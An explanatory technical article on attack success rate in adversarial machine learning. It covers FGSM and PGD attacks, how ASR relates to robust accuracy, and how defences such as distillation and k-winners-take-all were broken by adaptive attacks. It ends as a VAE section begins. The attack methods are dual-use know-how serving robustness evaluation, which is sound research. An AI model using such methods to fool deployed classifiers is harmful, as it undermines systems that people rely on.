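# Attack success rate as a measure of adversarial vulnerability, and where it misleads across models

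## What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempted attacks on a machine-learning model that count as successful under a stated criterion. Researchers report it for image classifiers, speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots, and often use it to rank models. If an attack succeeds on 60% of inputs against one model and on 30% against another, the second looks less vulnerable. But the rate also depends on the attack, the inputs the attacker starts from, the definition of success, and how well the model works when nobody attacks it.

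The measure comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea back through work on spam filters in 2004 and dates the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the usual illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the altered photograph a gibbon.

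### The threat model

A success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, and how far they may alter an input. The vocabulary is fairly settled. NIST calls an attack that alters the inputs to a finished model an evasion attack, as distinct from poisoning, which corrupts the training data. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy that concentrates on attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The announcement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the older edition uses "AI". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* attributes this usage to the Trump administration. The draft still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 definitions remain the final ones for now, as the draft is open for comment until 18 December.

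An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as a success, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Getting a model to label a panda as anything else is easier than getting it to label the panda as a school bus. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a targeted rate for one model isn't comparable to an untargeted rate for another.

An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to learn how a model performs in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues count adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs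 for a model's particular defences, as part of the white-box setting. An attacker without white-box access can also run a transfer attack, building adversarial examples on a substitute model and trying them on the real one.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all the numbers together, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting every number by 1/255 produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, produces a change of size 1 in both norms. This second change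 is 255 times larger than the first by ℓ∞, but smaller by ℓ2.

ε has a unit, too. The 0.007 of the panda is one 8-bit step after GoogLeNet's own rescaling of the pixels, whereas on a scale from 0 to 1 the same step is 0.004. And a larger budget gives the attacker every option that a smaller one did, plus more. DEEPSEC, a platform from 2019 for testing attacks and defences side by side, led its developers to conclude that misclassification rate alone is insufficient for judging an attack. An attack that fools a model nine times in ten by smearing the image is not obviously better than one that manages seven in ten invisibly.

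### Two gradient attacks

Training a classifier relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model, with parameters θ, gives less probability to the correct label y of input x. Training adjusts θ to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

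The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss, then backpropagates to the image instead of to the weights. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign, +1 or −1, and moves every value by ε in that direction. Finally, the attacker clips any value outside the valid range, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, to the nearest end of that range, a step described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula for a targeted attack as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)), where t is the label the attacker wants. The formula subtracts the step because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for t.

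An ℓ∞ budget lets each value in the image change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the best attack would therefore move every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, which requires only the sign of the gradient and not its size.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that near-linearity was also the reason such small changes work. In a single linear unit with weights w, adding a perturbation η to the input changes the output by w·η. If η = ε · sign(w), this change equals εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 0.007, the output changes by about 1,050 times m. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative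 contributions cancel on average.

Deep networks were close enough to linear for the attack to work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 drove the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deeper model, to 89.4%. A budget of 0.25 would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST images are nearly all pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training of the same kind of maxout network, a technique now called adversarial training, its error rate under FGSM fell to 17.9%.

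How much comfort to take from 17.9% depends on how good FGSM is, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its inventors designed it to be fast, not optimal. The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and looking again after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

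The attacker starts at a random point within the budget around x, computes the gradient there, and takes a step of size α, usually well below ε. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at its original value of 0.50 and always has a positive gradient goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. After a set number of steps, the attacker can begin again from another random start, and an input counts as broken if any run breaks it.

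Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed both methods in a single frame. A defender wants parameters that minimise the expected value of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, and FGSM and PGD are two methods for doing so. Any such method could get stuck, because a network's loss surface has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five test images and found that the maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated maxima with much higher loss that PGD never reaches.

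Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference of 18 percentage points comes entirely from the threat model, which sets how much the attacker knows.

### ASR, robust accuracy and the denominator

Let a test set hold N inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to x, and xᵢ′ for what the attack returns when it starts from xᵢ and stays within the budget. Let M be the number of inputs that the model gets right before any attack, so that clean accuracy is M/N. Then:

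Robust accuracy = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ) / N

ASR on initially correct inputs = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ) / M

This ASR therefore equals 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy). In a targeted attack, the condition f(xᵢ′) = t replaces f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ.

Dividing by M is common. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, attacks only the images that a model first gets right, and both *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) define untargeted success over the same subset. Other work divides by all N inputs, and there the numerator also varies. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) treats the result as the drop in accuracy, which counts only the inputs that the attack flipped. *RDI*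 (2025) sets adversarial accuracy equal to 1 − ASR, which matches robust accuracy over all inputs only if inputs that the model already got wrong count as successful attacks.

Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, and model B has 70% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy.

| What the rate counts | Formula | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped inputs, out of those first classified correctly | 1 − robust / clean | 47.4% | 35.7% | B |
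| Flipped inputs, out of all inputs | clean − robust | 45% | 25% | B |
| All errors under attack, out of all inputs | 1 − robust | 50% | 55% | A |

A is the better choice for deployment under attack, because it still classifies 50 of every 100 inputs correctly, compared with 45 for B. B has the lower attack success rate on initially correct inputs largely because it had fewer correct answers for the attack to change. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label. On a balanced set of ten classes, its accuracy is 10% with or without an attack, and its ASR is zero.

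There is still a reasonable argument for the first row. *RobustBlack* (2024) adopts ASR because robust accuracy combines the model's initial accuracy with its resistance to perturbation, and a researcher may want to study only the resistance. Dividing by M does not fully separate the two, because each model is then tested on different inputs. Suppose A correctly classifies everything that B does, plus 25 further inputs in every hundred, which are presumably harder. If the attack flips all 25, it flips only 20 of the 70 inputs that both models classify correctly, or 28.6%, and A is the more robust model on those shared inputs. If it flips none of the 25, it flips 45 of the 70, or 64.3%. The published totals are consistent with both cases. A fair comparison of resistance would attack only the shared inputs, but a paper that reports clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy at least lets readers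 calculate every row of the table. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) treats ASR over all images as equivalent to robust accuracy. That is true of the third row, but calculating the second also requires clean accuracy.

### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

A perfect attack would fool the model on every input where some allowed perturbation can do so. Its success rate, ASR*, is the fraction of inputs that have such a perturbation. When a real attack succeeds on an input, it has found one, so the input also counts toward ASR*. When a real attack fails, it shows only that one search, with a limited number of steps and particular starting points, didn't find an adversarial example. One may still exist within the perturbation budget. The measured ASR is therefore at most ASR*, and the measured robust accuracy is at least the true robust accuracy.

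*RobustBlack* notes that calculating the true attack success rate, ASR*, exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for perturbation budgets in the usual norms even for a single-layer network, so nobody computes it directly. The gap between a measured rate and the true one depends on the strength of the attack.

This calls for caution with a single model, but it is a bigger problem when comparing models, because the gap between the measured and the true rate can differ between them. Suppose PGD succeeds on 30% of inputs against model C and 40% against model D, while a perfect attacker would reach 90% and 45%. Both measurements are valid lower bounds, but they rank the models in the wrong order. This can happen when C's gradients mislead or stall the attack, a condition known as masked gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good under weak attacks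 and then failed against stronger ones, and they call for testing any new defence with adaptive attacks. DEEPSEC did not meet that standard. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that it tested each defence with attacks built against undefended models, so a defence could score well without being tested by an attacker who knew about it. Carlini also found faulty implementations that did about half as well as existing baselines. These objections do not undermine DEEPSEC's point about misclassification rates, but they leave little reason to trust its rankings of defences.

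Running several attacks and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds gives a tighter lower bound on the true rate, provided the counted successes are genuine. The measured rate can exceed the true one if the attack code exceeds the budget, if it alters a 3 until a person would call it an 8, or if the judge of a chatbot's answers wrongly labels a harmless reply as harmful. The measured rate also has sampling error. For example, a rate of 40% on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

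Certified bounds give a lower limit on robust accuracy. In randomised smoothing, for example, the defender replaces a classifier with a new one that outputs the original's most likely prediction when Gaussian noise is added to the input. A proof then guarantees that no ℓ2 perturbation under a certain size can change that output. True robust accuracy must lie between the share of test inputs that are both correct and certified at ε and the accuracy that remains under the best known attack. If 40% of inputs are correct and certified, and 60% are still classified correctly under the best attack, true robust accuracy is somewhere between 40% and 60%. Smoothing somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

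Vulnerability can also be measured by the minimum perturbation r(x), the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* estimates it by a binary search over ε. An attack can only overestimate r(x), for the same reason that it underestimates ASR*. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists the mixture of fixed-budget rates and median perturbation sizes among the obstacles to comparing published attacks. A curve of ASR* over all budgets includes both, because ASR* at budget ε is the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε, and the median minimum perturbation is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%. Plotting the curves for two models also shows whether their ranking changes with the budget, since one may hold up better at 2/255 and the other at 8/255.

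### Autoencoders and three meanings of sparsity

Everything so far has assumed a classifier, whose answers are right or wrong. An autoencoder gives no such answers. It consists of an encoder, which turns an input x into an internal code z, and a decoder, which turns z back into a reconstruction x̂ of the input. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, usually the mean squared error:

reconstruction loss = (1/d) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

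where d is the number of values in the input. Typically the code is smaller than the input, or restricted in some other way, so that the network has to pick up regularities in the data instead of copying. Attacks on autoencoders exist, but with no label to flip, whoever runs the test must decide how far a reconstruction has to move before the attack has succeeded.

A low reconstruction loss does not show that a model is robust, because the loss measures how faithfully the network copies ordinary inputs. A network that copies its input perfectly has a loss of zero, but it also passes every perturbation straight through to the output. An attacker cannot change the output of a network that always returns the average training image, even though that network has a high loss. Judged by how far the output moves, this useless network is the more robust of the two, much like the constant classifier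 with its ASR of zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an autoencoder that researchers train on the internal activations of another network, generally in the hope that individual code units will correspond to concepts a person can recognise. In a common design, an activation vector a goes through

z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ),  â = W_d z + b_d

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the code units and so pushes most of them to zero, the more strongly the larger λ is. (Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest units.) The code is usually much wider than the activation: 768 activation values might become 24,576 code units, of which 50 are active on a given input. That count of active units is the L0. Pushing it down generally raises the reconstruction error, so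 an L0 without the error beside it leaves out half of the trade.

"Sparsity" has three related meanings. In the sense of L0, it describes a model's internal code. Feature sparsity describes the data and is the probability that a feature of the input is zero; feature density is one minus that probability. With 100 features and a sparsity of 0.99, an input has one feature present on average. A sparse perturbation is an attack that changes only a few pixels, or a few frames of a video, so the ℓ0 norm measures the attacker's budget. FGSM, by contrast, changes every value that has a non-zero gradient.

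Feature sparsity in the data, a limit on the number of altered pixels, and a sparse code are independent of one another, and they affect a measured success rate differently. An SAE with 50 active units places no limit on how many pixels an attacker may change, and changing a single pixel can alter many code units at once. Changing feature sparsity changes the data, so two models trained and tested at different sparsities were not evaluated on the same data. Limiting the number of altered pixels changes what the attacker is allowed to do. A sparse code can interfere with the attack itself, because a ReLU unit that is off returns a gradient of zero, which gives FGSM and PGD no information about the input changes that would switch it on. The measured rate may then fall even though an attacker using another search method could still find those changes.

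## Defences that stopped the attack but left the adversarial examples

A defence can lower an attack's success rate by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find. If it only makes them harder to find, the protection lasts until someone searches in another way. Masked gradients, for example, hide adversarial examples from any attack that follows the gradient. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, appeared robust because of masked gradients.

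### Defensive distillation

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation and reported that it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. The method relies on the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores z (the logits) into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher T gives flatter probabilities. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its output probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and deploys it with T set back to 1.

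Returning the softmax temperature to T = 1 after training leaves the attack without a usable gradient. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the summed size of the logits at 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At T = 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. If the correct class leads the runner-up by 5 in an ordinary network, the runner-up's probability is e⁻⁵ of the winner's, or 0.7%. When the lead grows to 500, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

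The derivative of pᵢ with respect to zⱼ is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) when i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. These derivatives are all zero when every stored probability is exactly 0 or 1. Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation with an attack that chooses which pixels to change by their effect on the softmax output. On the distilled network, the attack computed these effects as zero, so it had no basis for choosing pixels.

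Carlini and Wagner bypassed the softmax. For a target label t, their attack minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a constant times

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

The expression inside the outer brackets is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, and κ sets the margin by which the target must lead before the attack stops trying to increase it. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient of this expression by 100 without changing its direction. The attack found targeted adversarial examples for 100% of test images on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, in each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

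The 0.5% and 100% success rates, however, were measured under different limits. The earlier attack stopped after changing a set number of pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change. Comparing distances is fairer. For a randomly chosen target, distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore helped somewhat, particularly on CIFAR-10, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes each by less than three 8-bit steps.

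The temperature experiment is harder to explain away. Papernot and colleagues had seen success on MNIST fall from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the fall with the old attack. With their own, the correlation between temperature and distance to the nearest adversarial example was −0.05. Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away. (One oddity remains. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax should restore the gradient, and it does rescue one older attack, but FGSM still fails, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.)

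### k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to mask gradients, which distillation had done by accident. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced ReLU with k-WTA, an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity ratio γ is k as a share of the layer's width, so γ = 0.1 leaves one unit in ten active.

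For example, suppose a layer has two units and k = 1, and the next layer computes 3 times the first unit minus 3 times the second. If the units' values are 2.00 and 1.99, the layer keeps only the first, and the result is 6.00. If a tiny change to the input makes them 1.99 and 2.00, the layer keeps only the second, and the result is −6.00. ReLU would keep both units, so the same change would move the result only from 0.03 to −0.03.

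ReLU switches a unit off only as its value reaches zero, when it has stopped contributing, but k-WTA can switch off a unit whose value is still large. A smaller γ raises the values at the cut-off, which makes the jumps larger.

While the same units stay active, the network is a linear function of its input, and the gradient describes that linear piece correctly. It carries no information about the next piece, where the output may start at a very different value. Xiao and colleagues also proved that in a layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the change of input that will almost certainly alter the set of active units. Scaling the whole input up or down is an exception when the biases are zero, because it preserves the ranking of the units. Training still works because one weight update changes the active units for only a few training images, and the loss averages over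 all the images.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The claimed figure is the lowest accuracy Xiao and colleagues measured under any single attack. The last column comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), who attacked the released defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-evaluated |
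|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The claimed figures correspond to an ASR on initially correct inputs of 35.7% for the adversarially trained k-WTA network and 47.8% for its ReLU counterpart. The re-evaluated figure raises the k-WTA rate to 99.8%. The ReLU rate comes only from Xiao and colleagues' attacks, and a stronger attack might raise it too, but it would have to more than double to restore the original ranking.

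Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. So they replaced the gradient at a single point with the average slope of the loss around the image, which they estimated at each of 100 steps from 20,000 random perturbations. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall slope. This takes a lot of computation, around two million evaluations per image, but it needed no new technique.

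Xiao and colleagues checked for masked gradients by running a transfer attack from another network. It did worse than their gradient attacks, which they took as a sign that the gradients were not masked. Tramèr and colleagues replied that transfer attacks are often weak, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack is unlikely to refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or lower, and both k-WTA claims were in that region.

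Adversarial training by itself does help, but if the attack that generates the training examples can't find good ones, the network learns to resist only that attack. Adding k-WTA seems to have deprived the adversarially trained network of most of the robustness that adversarial training alone would have given it.

### A sparse autoencoding front end

*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) puts a sparse encoder in front of an ordinary image classifier. The encoder works on pixels, unlike the sparse autoencoders used in language models. It cuts a CIFAR-10 image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels and compares each patch with a learned dictionary of 500 patterns. For each patch, it keeps the 50 strongest matches, drops each of those at random with probability 0.95, and retains little more than the sign of the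 rest. It also discards any match weaker than three times the largest change an attacker with ε = 8/255 could make to it, so such an attacker can switch entries of the code on or off but cannot flip a sign. A decoder then turns the code into an input with the shape of an image for the classifier.

Reducing a number to its sign gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Bakiskan and colleagues adapted their attacks. They ran the real encoder forwards but replaced that step with a smooth curve when computing the gradient. They also averaged gradients over 40 random draws to account for the random dropping. Another version of the attack treated the entire autoencoder as if it left the image unchanged. Finally, they built a copy of the defence whose decoder had learned to reconstruct the image, attacked the copy, and used the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

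They repeated the tests with parts of the encoder removed. The table gives accuracy in each case.

| Attack | Full defence | Without thresholding and rounding | Without random dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.06% | 81.68% | 76.93% |
| White-box, autoencoder treated as identity | 79.48% | 74.05% | 76.92% |
| White-box, smooth stand-in for rounding | 61.28% | 38.48% | 76.61% |
| Transfer from the reconstructing copy | 39.53% | 37.95% | 34.68% |

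Thresholding and rounding seem to reduce ASR by 23 percentage points under the better white-box attack, but by less than two under the transfer attack. Most of their apparent benefit therefore came from blocking the gradient. The last column shows a more extreme case. Without random dropping, the white-box attack succeeds on 0.4% of initially correct inputs, while the transfer attack succeeds on 54.9% against the same network with the same budget.

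Bakiskan and colleagues suspect that the reconstructing decoder gives the attacker better information about what the encoder has kept, and they found that the transferred perturbations corrupted a larger share of patches. They treat 39.53% as the result for their defence, rather than 61.28%. In their tests, three adversarially trained networks with the same classifier design kept between 42% and 46% accuracy against PGD with up to 100 steps and 50 restarts. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their defence did better, with 65.45% accuracy compared with 59.46% for the best adversarially trained network at the same ε.

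Both comparisons probably make the front end look more robust than it is, because the strongest attack on it was optimised for a different network. An equally good search aimed directly at the defence should do at least as well.

### How to tell that an attack has failed

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say it should be built only after the defence is completely specified. Tramèr and colleagues reported that by 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack, but they still broke all thirteen defences they examined. The defenders had often reused an attack adapted to someone else's defence. It therefore helps to be able to check the results for signs that the attack failed.

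**A transfer or black-box attack beats the white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can also submit the transferred images, so if those images fool the model more often, the white-box search missed adversarial examples within the budget. The front end showed this sign twice. Even examples built on an unrelated adversarially trained classifier reduced its accuracy to 57.76%, lower than the best white-box attack did. The absence of this sign is only weak evidence that the white-box attack was adequate, as the k-WTA case shows.

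If an attack's measured success rate does not rise with the perturbation budget ε, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true success rate cannot fall as ε grows, and eventually it has to become very high. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so only images of that class can still be classified correctly, or about 10% on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that attacks on one defence, a classifier built from variational autoencoders, did not reduce accuracy to zero even at ε = 0.5, and concluded that the attacks were inadequate.

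Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), turn this into an automatic check by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the image. Adversarial examples then certainly exist, because the attack could turn the image into a real photograph of another class. If the attack still fails, its search is stuck. On a distilled network, it failed for all ten images they tried.

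**Adding steps makes no difference, or a large one.** A plateau is ambiguous, because a sound attack also levels off once it has found all the adversarial examples it can. If the loss never moved, or jumped about as it did for k-WTA, that suggests the search made no progress. If the loss is still improving at the last step, the attack stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues flag any run where the final ten steps contribute 1% or more of the total improvement. They re-tested an ensemble defence whose robust accuracy had been 48% against 10 steps of PGD, and it fell to 0% after 100 steps.

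**The attack does no better than leaving the image alone.** The original image is always within the perturbation budget, so an attack that only matches the model's ordinary error rate over all inputs has achieved nothing. For example, an attack that treated the front end as an identity function only lowered accuracy from 80.06% to 79.48%. The test is stricter for a model with internal randomness, because the attacker can resubmit the same image until the model misclassifies it. The autoencoder-based classifier misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time on repeated tries. Random noise with a few thousand attempts per image lowered its MNIST accuracy below 50%, whereas extra PGD steps had been ineffective.

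Some attacks fail because of bugs in their code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the final image of a run even if that image failed and an earlier one had succeeded. In the original k-WTA evaluation, this bug discarded a success on 23% of the images.

The measured success rate also depends on how results from several attacks are combined. Suppose one attack breaks the first 50 of 100 images and another breaks the remaining 50. Each has a success rate of 50%, but together they break all 100 images. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting image by image, which gives a combined success rate of 100%. Xiao and colleagues' "worst-case" figure was the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which would be 50% in this example.

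Pintor and colleagues point out that passing all these checks does not establish robustness. False alarms also seem possible. They tested six more recent image defences, and the unlimited-budget check failed on at least two of ten images for each. They conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable, but that may be too strong, because a search can get stuck far from the original image and still work properly within 8/255 of it.

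### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed suite

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would no longer choose the attack and its settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. It also halves its step size when the loss stops improving. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, runs AutoAttack on the models that researchers submit.

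In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much each attack in the suite added to the ASR. They tested three adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and one k-WTA network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the cumulative ASR over all 1,000 images as each attack is added, without random starts or averaging.

| Attack added | How it searches | Three adversarially trained networks | k-WTA |
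|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss | 28.6%, 38.8%, 40.3% | 64.3% |
| APGD-T | PGD towards each of the likeliest wrong labels | 32.2%, 41.4%, 41.8% | 75.6% |
| FAB-T | Looks for the nearest misclassified point | 32.2%, 41.4%, 41.9% | 75.6% |
| Square | Alters random squares, using the model's scores and no gradient | 32.2%, 41.4%, 41.9% | 86.5% |

APGD-T uses a loss that would have exposed defensive distillation. It divides the gap between the correct and the target logit by another difference between logits:

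(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

where z₍₁₎ is the largest logit, z₍₃₎ the third largest and z₍₄₎ the fourth. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies top and bottom alike and changes nothing. In Pintor and colleagues' tests on 100 images, a distilled network kept 99% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against APGD with an untargeted loss of this type. Neither loss is best everywhere. Against a defence that tries to detect adversarial inputs, cross-entropy brought accuracy down to 3%, while the ratio loss left it at 68%.

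On the adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks found almost no adversarial examples, yet they raised the number of evaluations per image from about 1,440 to 6,683 for the first network. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend using only the first two attacks unless the tester suspects masked gradients. But Square is one way to detect masked gradients. RobustBench flags a result as potentially flawed when Square finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. Dropping Square is reasonable only if the tester checks for masked gradients another way, such as Pintor and colleagues' check of how much the loss varies over 100 tiny random changes to an image.

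Even the full AutoAttack suite failed on 13.5% of images for the k-WTA network, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack had failed on almost none. AutoAttack can average over random changes to the input, but this made almost no difference in Melis and colleagues' tests. The attack success rate on k-WTA stayed between 86.2% and 86.7% with or without averaging, and with or without random starts. Pintor and colleagues, using 100 images, measured k-WTA's accuracy as 67% under a version of the original attack, 35% and 28% under the two forms of APGD, and 9% when the attack averaged over 2,000 random points per step. Their indicators still suggested that a better attack could lower it further. The three groups may not have tested identically trained networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but in each case the attack that took account of the jumps did much better than the standard ones.

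The same attack suite can be stronger against one model than another. AutoAttack probably ranks the three adversarially trained networks fairly, since attacks that search in quite different ways give results within a fraction of a point of each other on these networks. However, adding the k-WTA network to that ranking would be unwise.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Later automated attacks have come a little closer to adaptive ones. Adaptive AutoAttack, which tries many combinations of attacks and losses on each model, outperforms the original AutoAttack by some margin, though Pintor and colleagues note that it needs far more computing. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* described a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training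 has withstood adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on clean inputs, and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

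## Variational autoencoders, where success has no natural threshold

Autoencoders do not output a label that an attack could change. Most research on attacking them concerns the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code.

For each value in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The network draws a code z at random from that distribution and decodes it. Training minimises

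reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for input x, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Because of the KL term, a code drawn from p(z) should decode to a plausible image, so the network can generate new images. Reducing the KL term also tends to increase the reconstruction error, because the decoder can reconstruct two images differently only if their codes differ. A standard VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE uses a larger value.

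Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, describe why someone might attack a VAE. In their example, a sender and a receiver share a VAE and save bandwidth by transmitting only codes. An attacker posts a picture of a kitten, the sender encodes it and sends the code, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

### Attacking the code or the output

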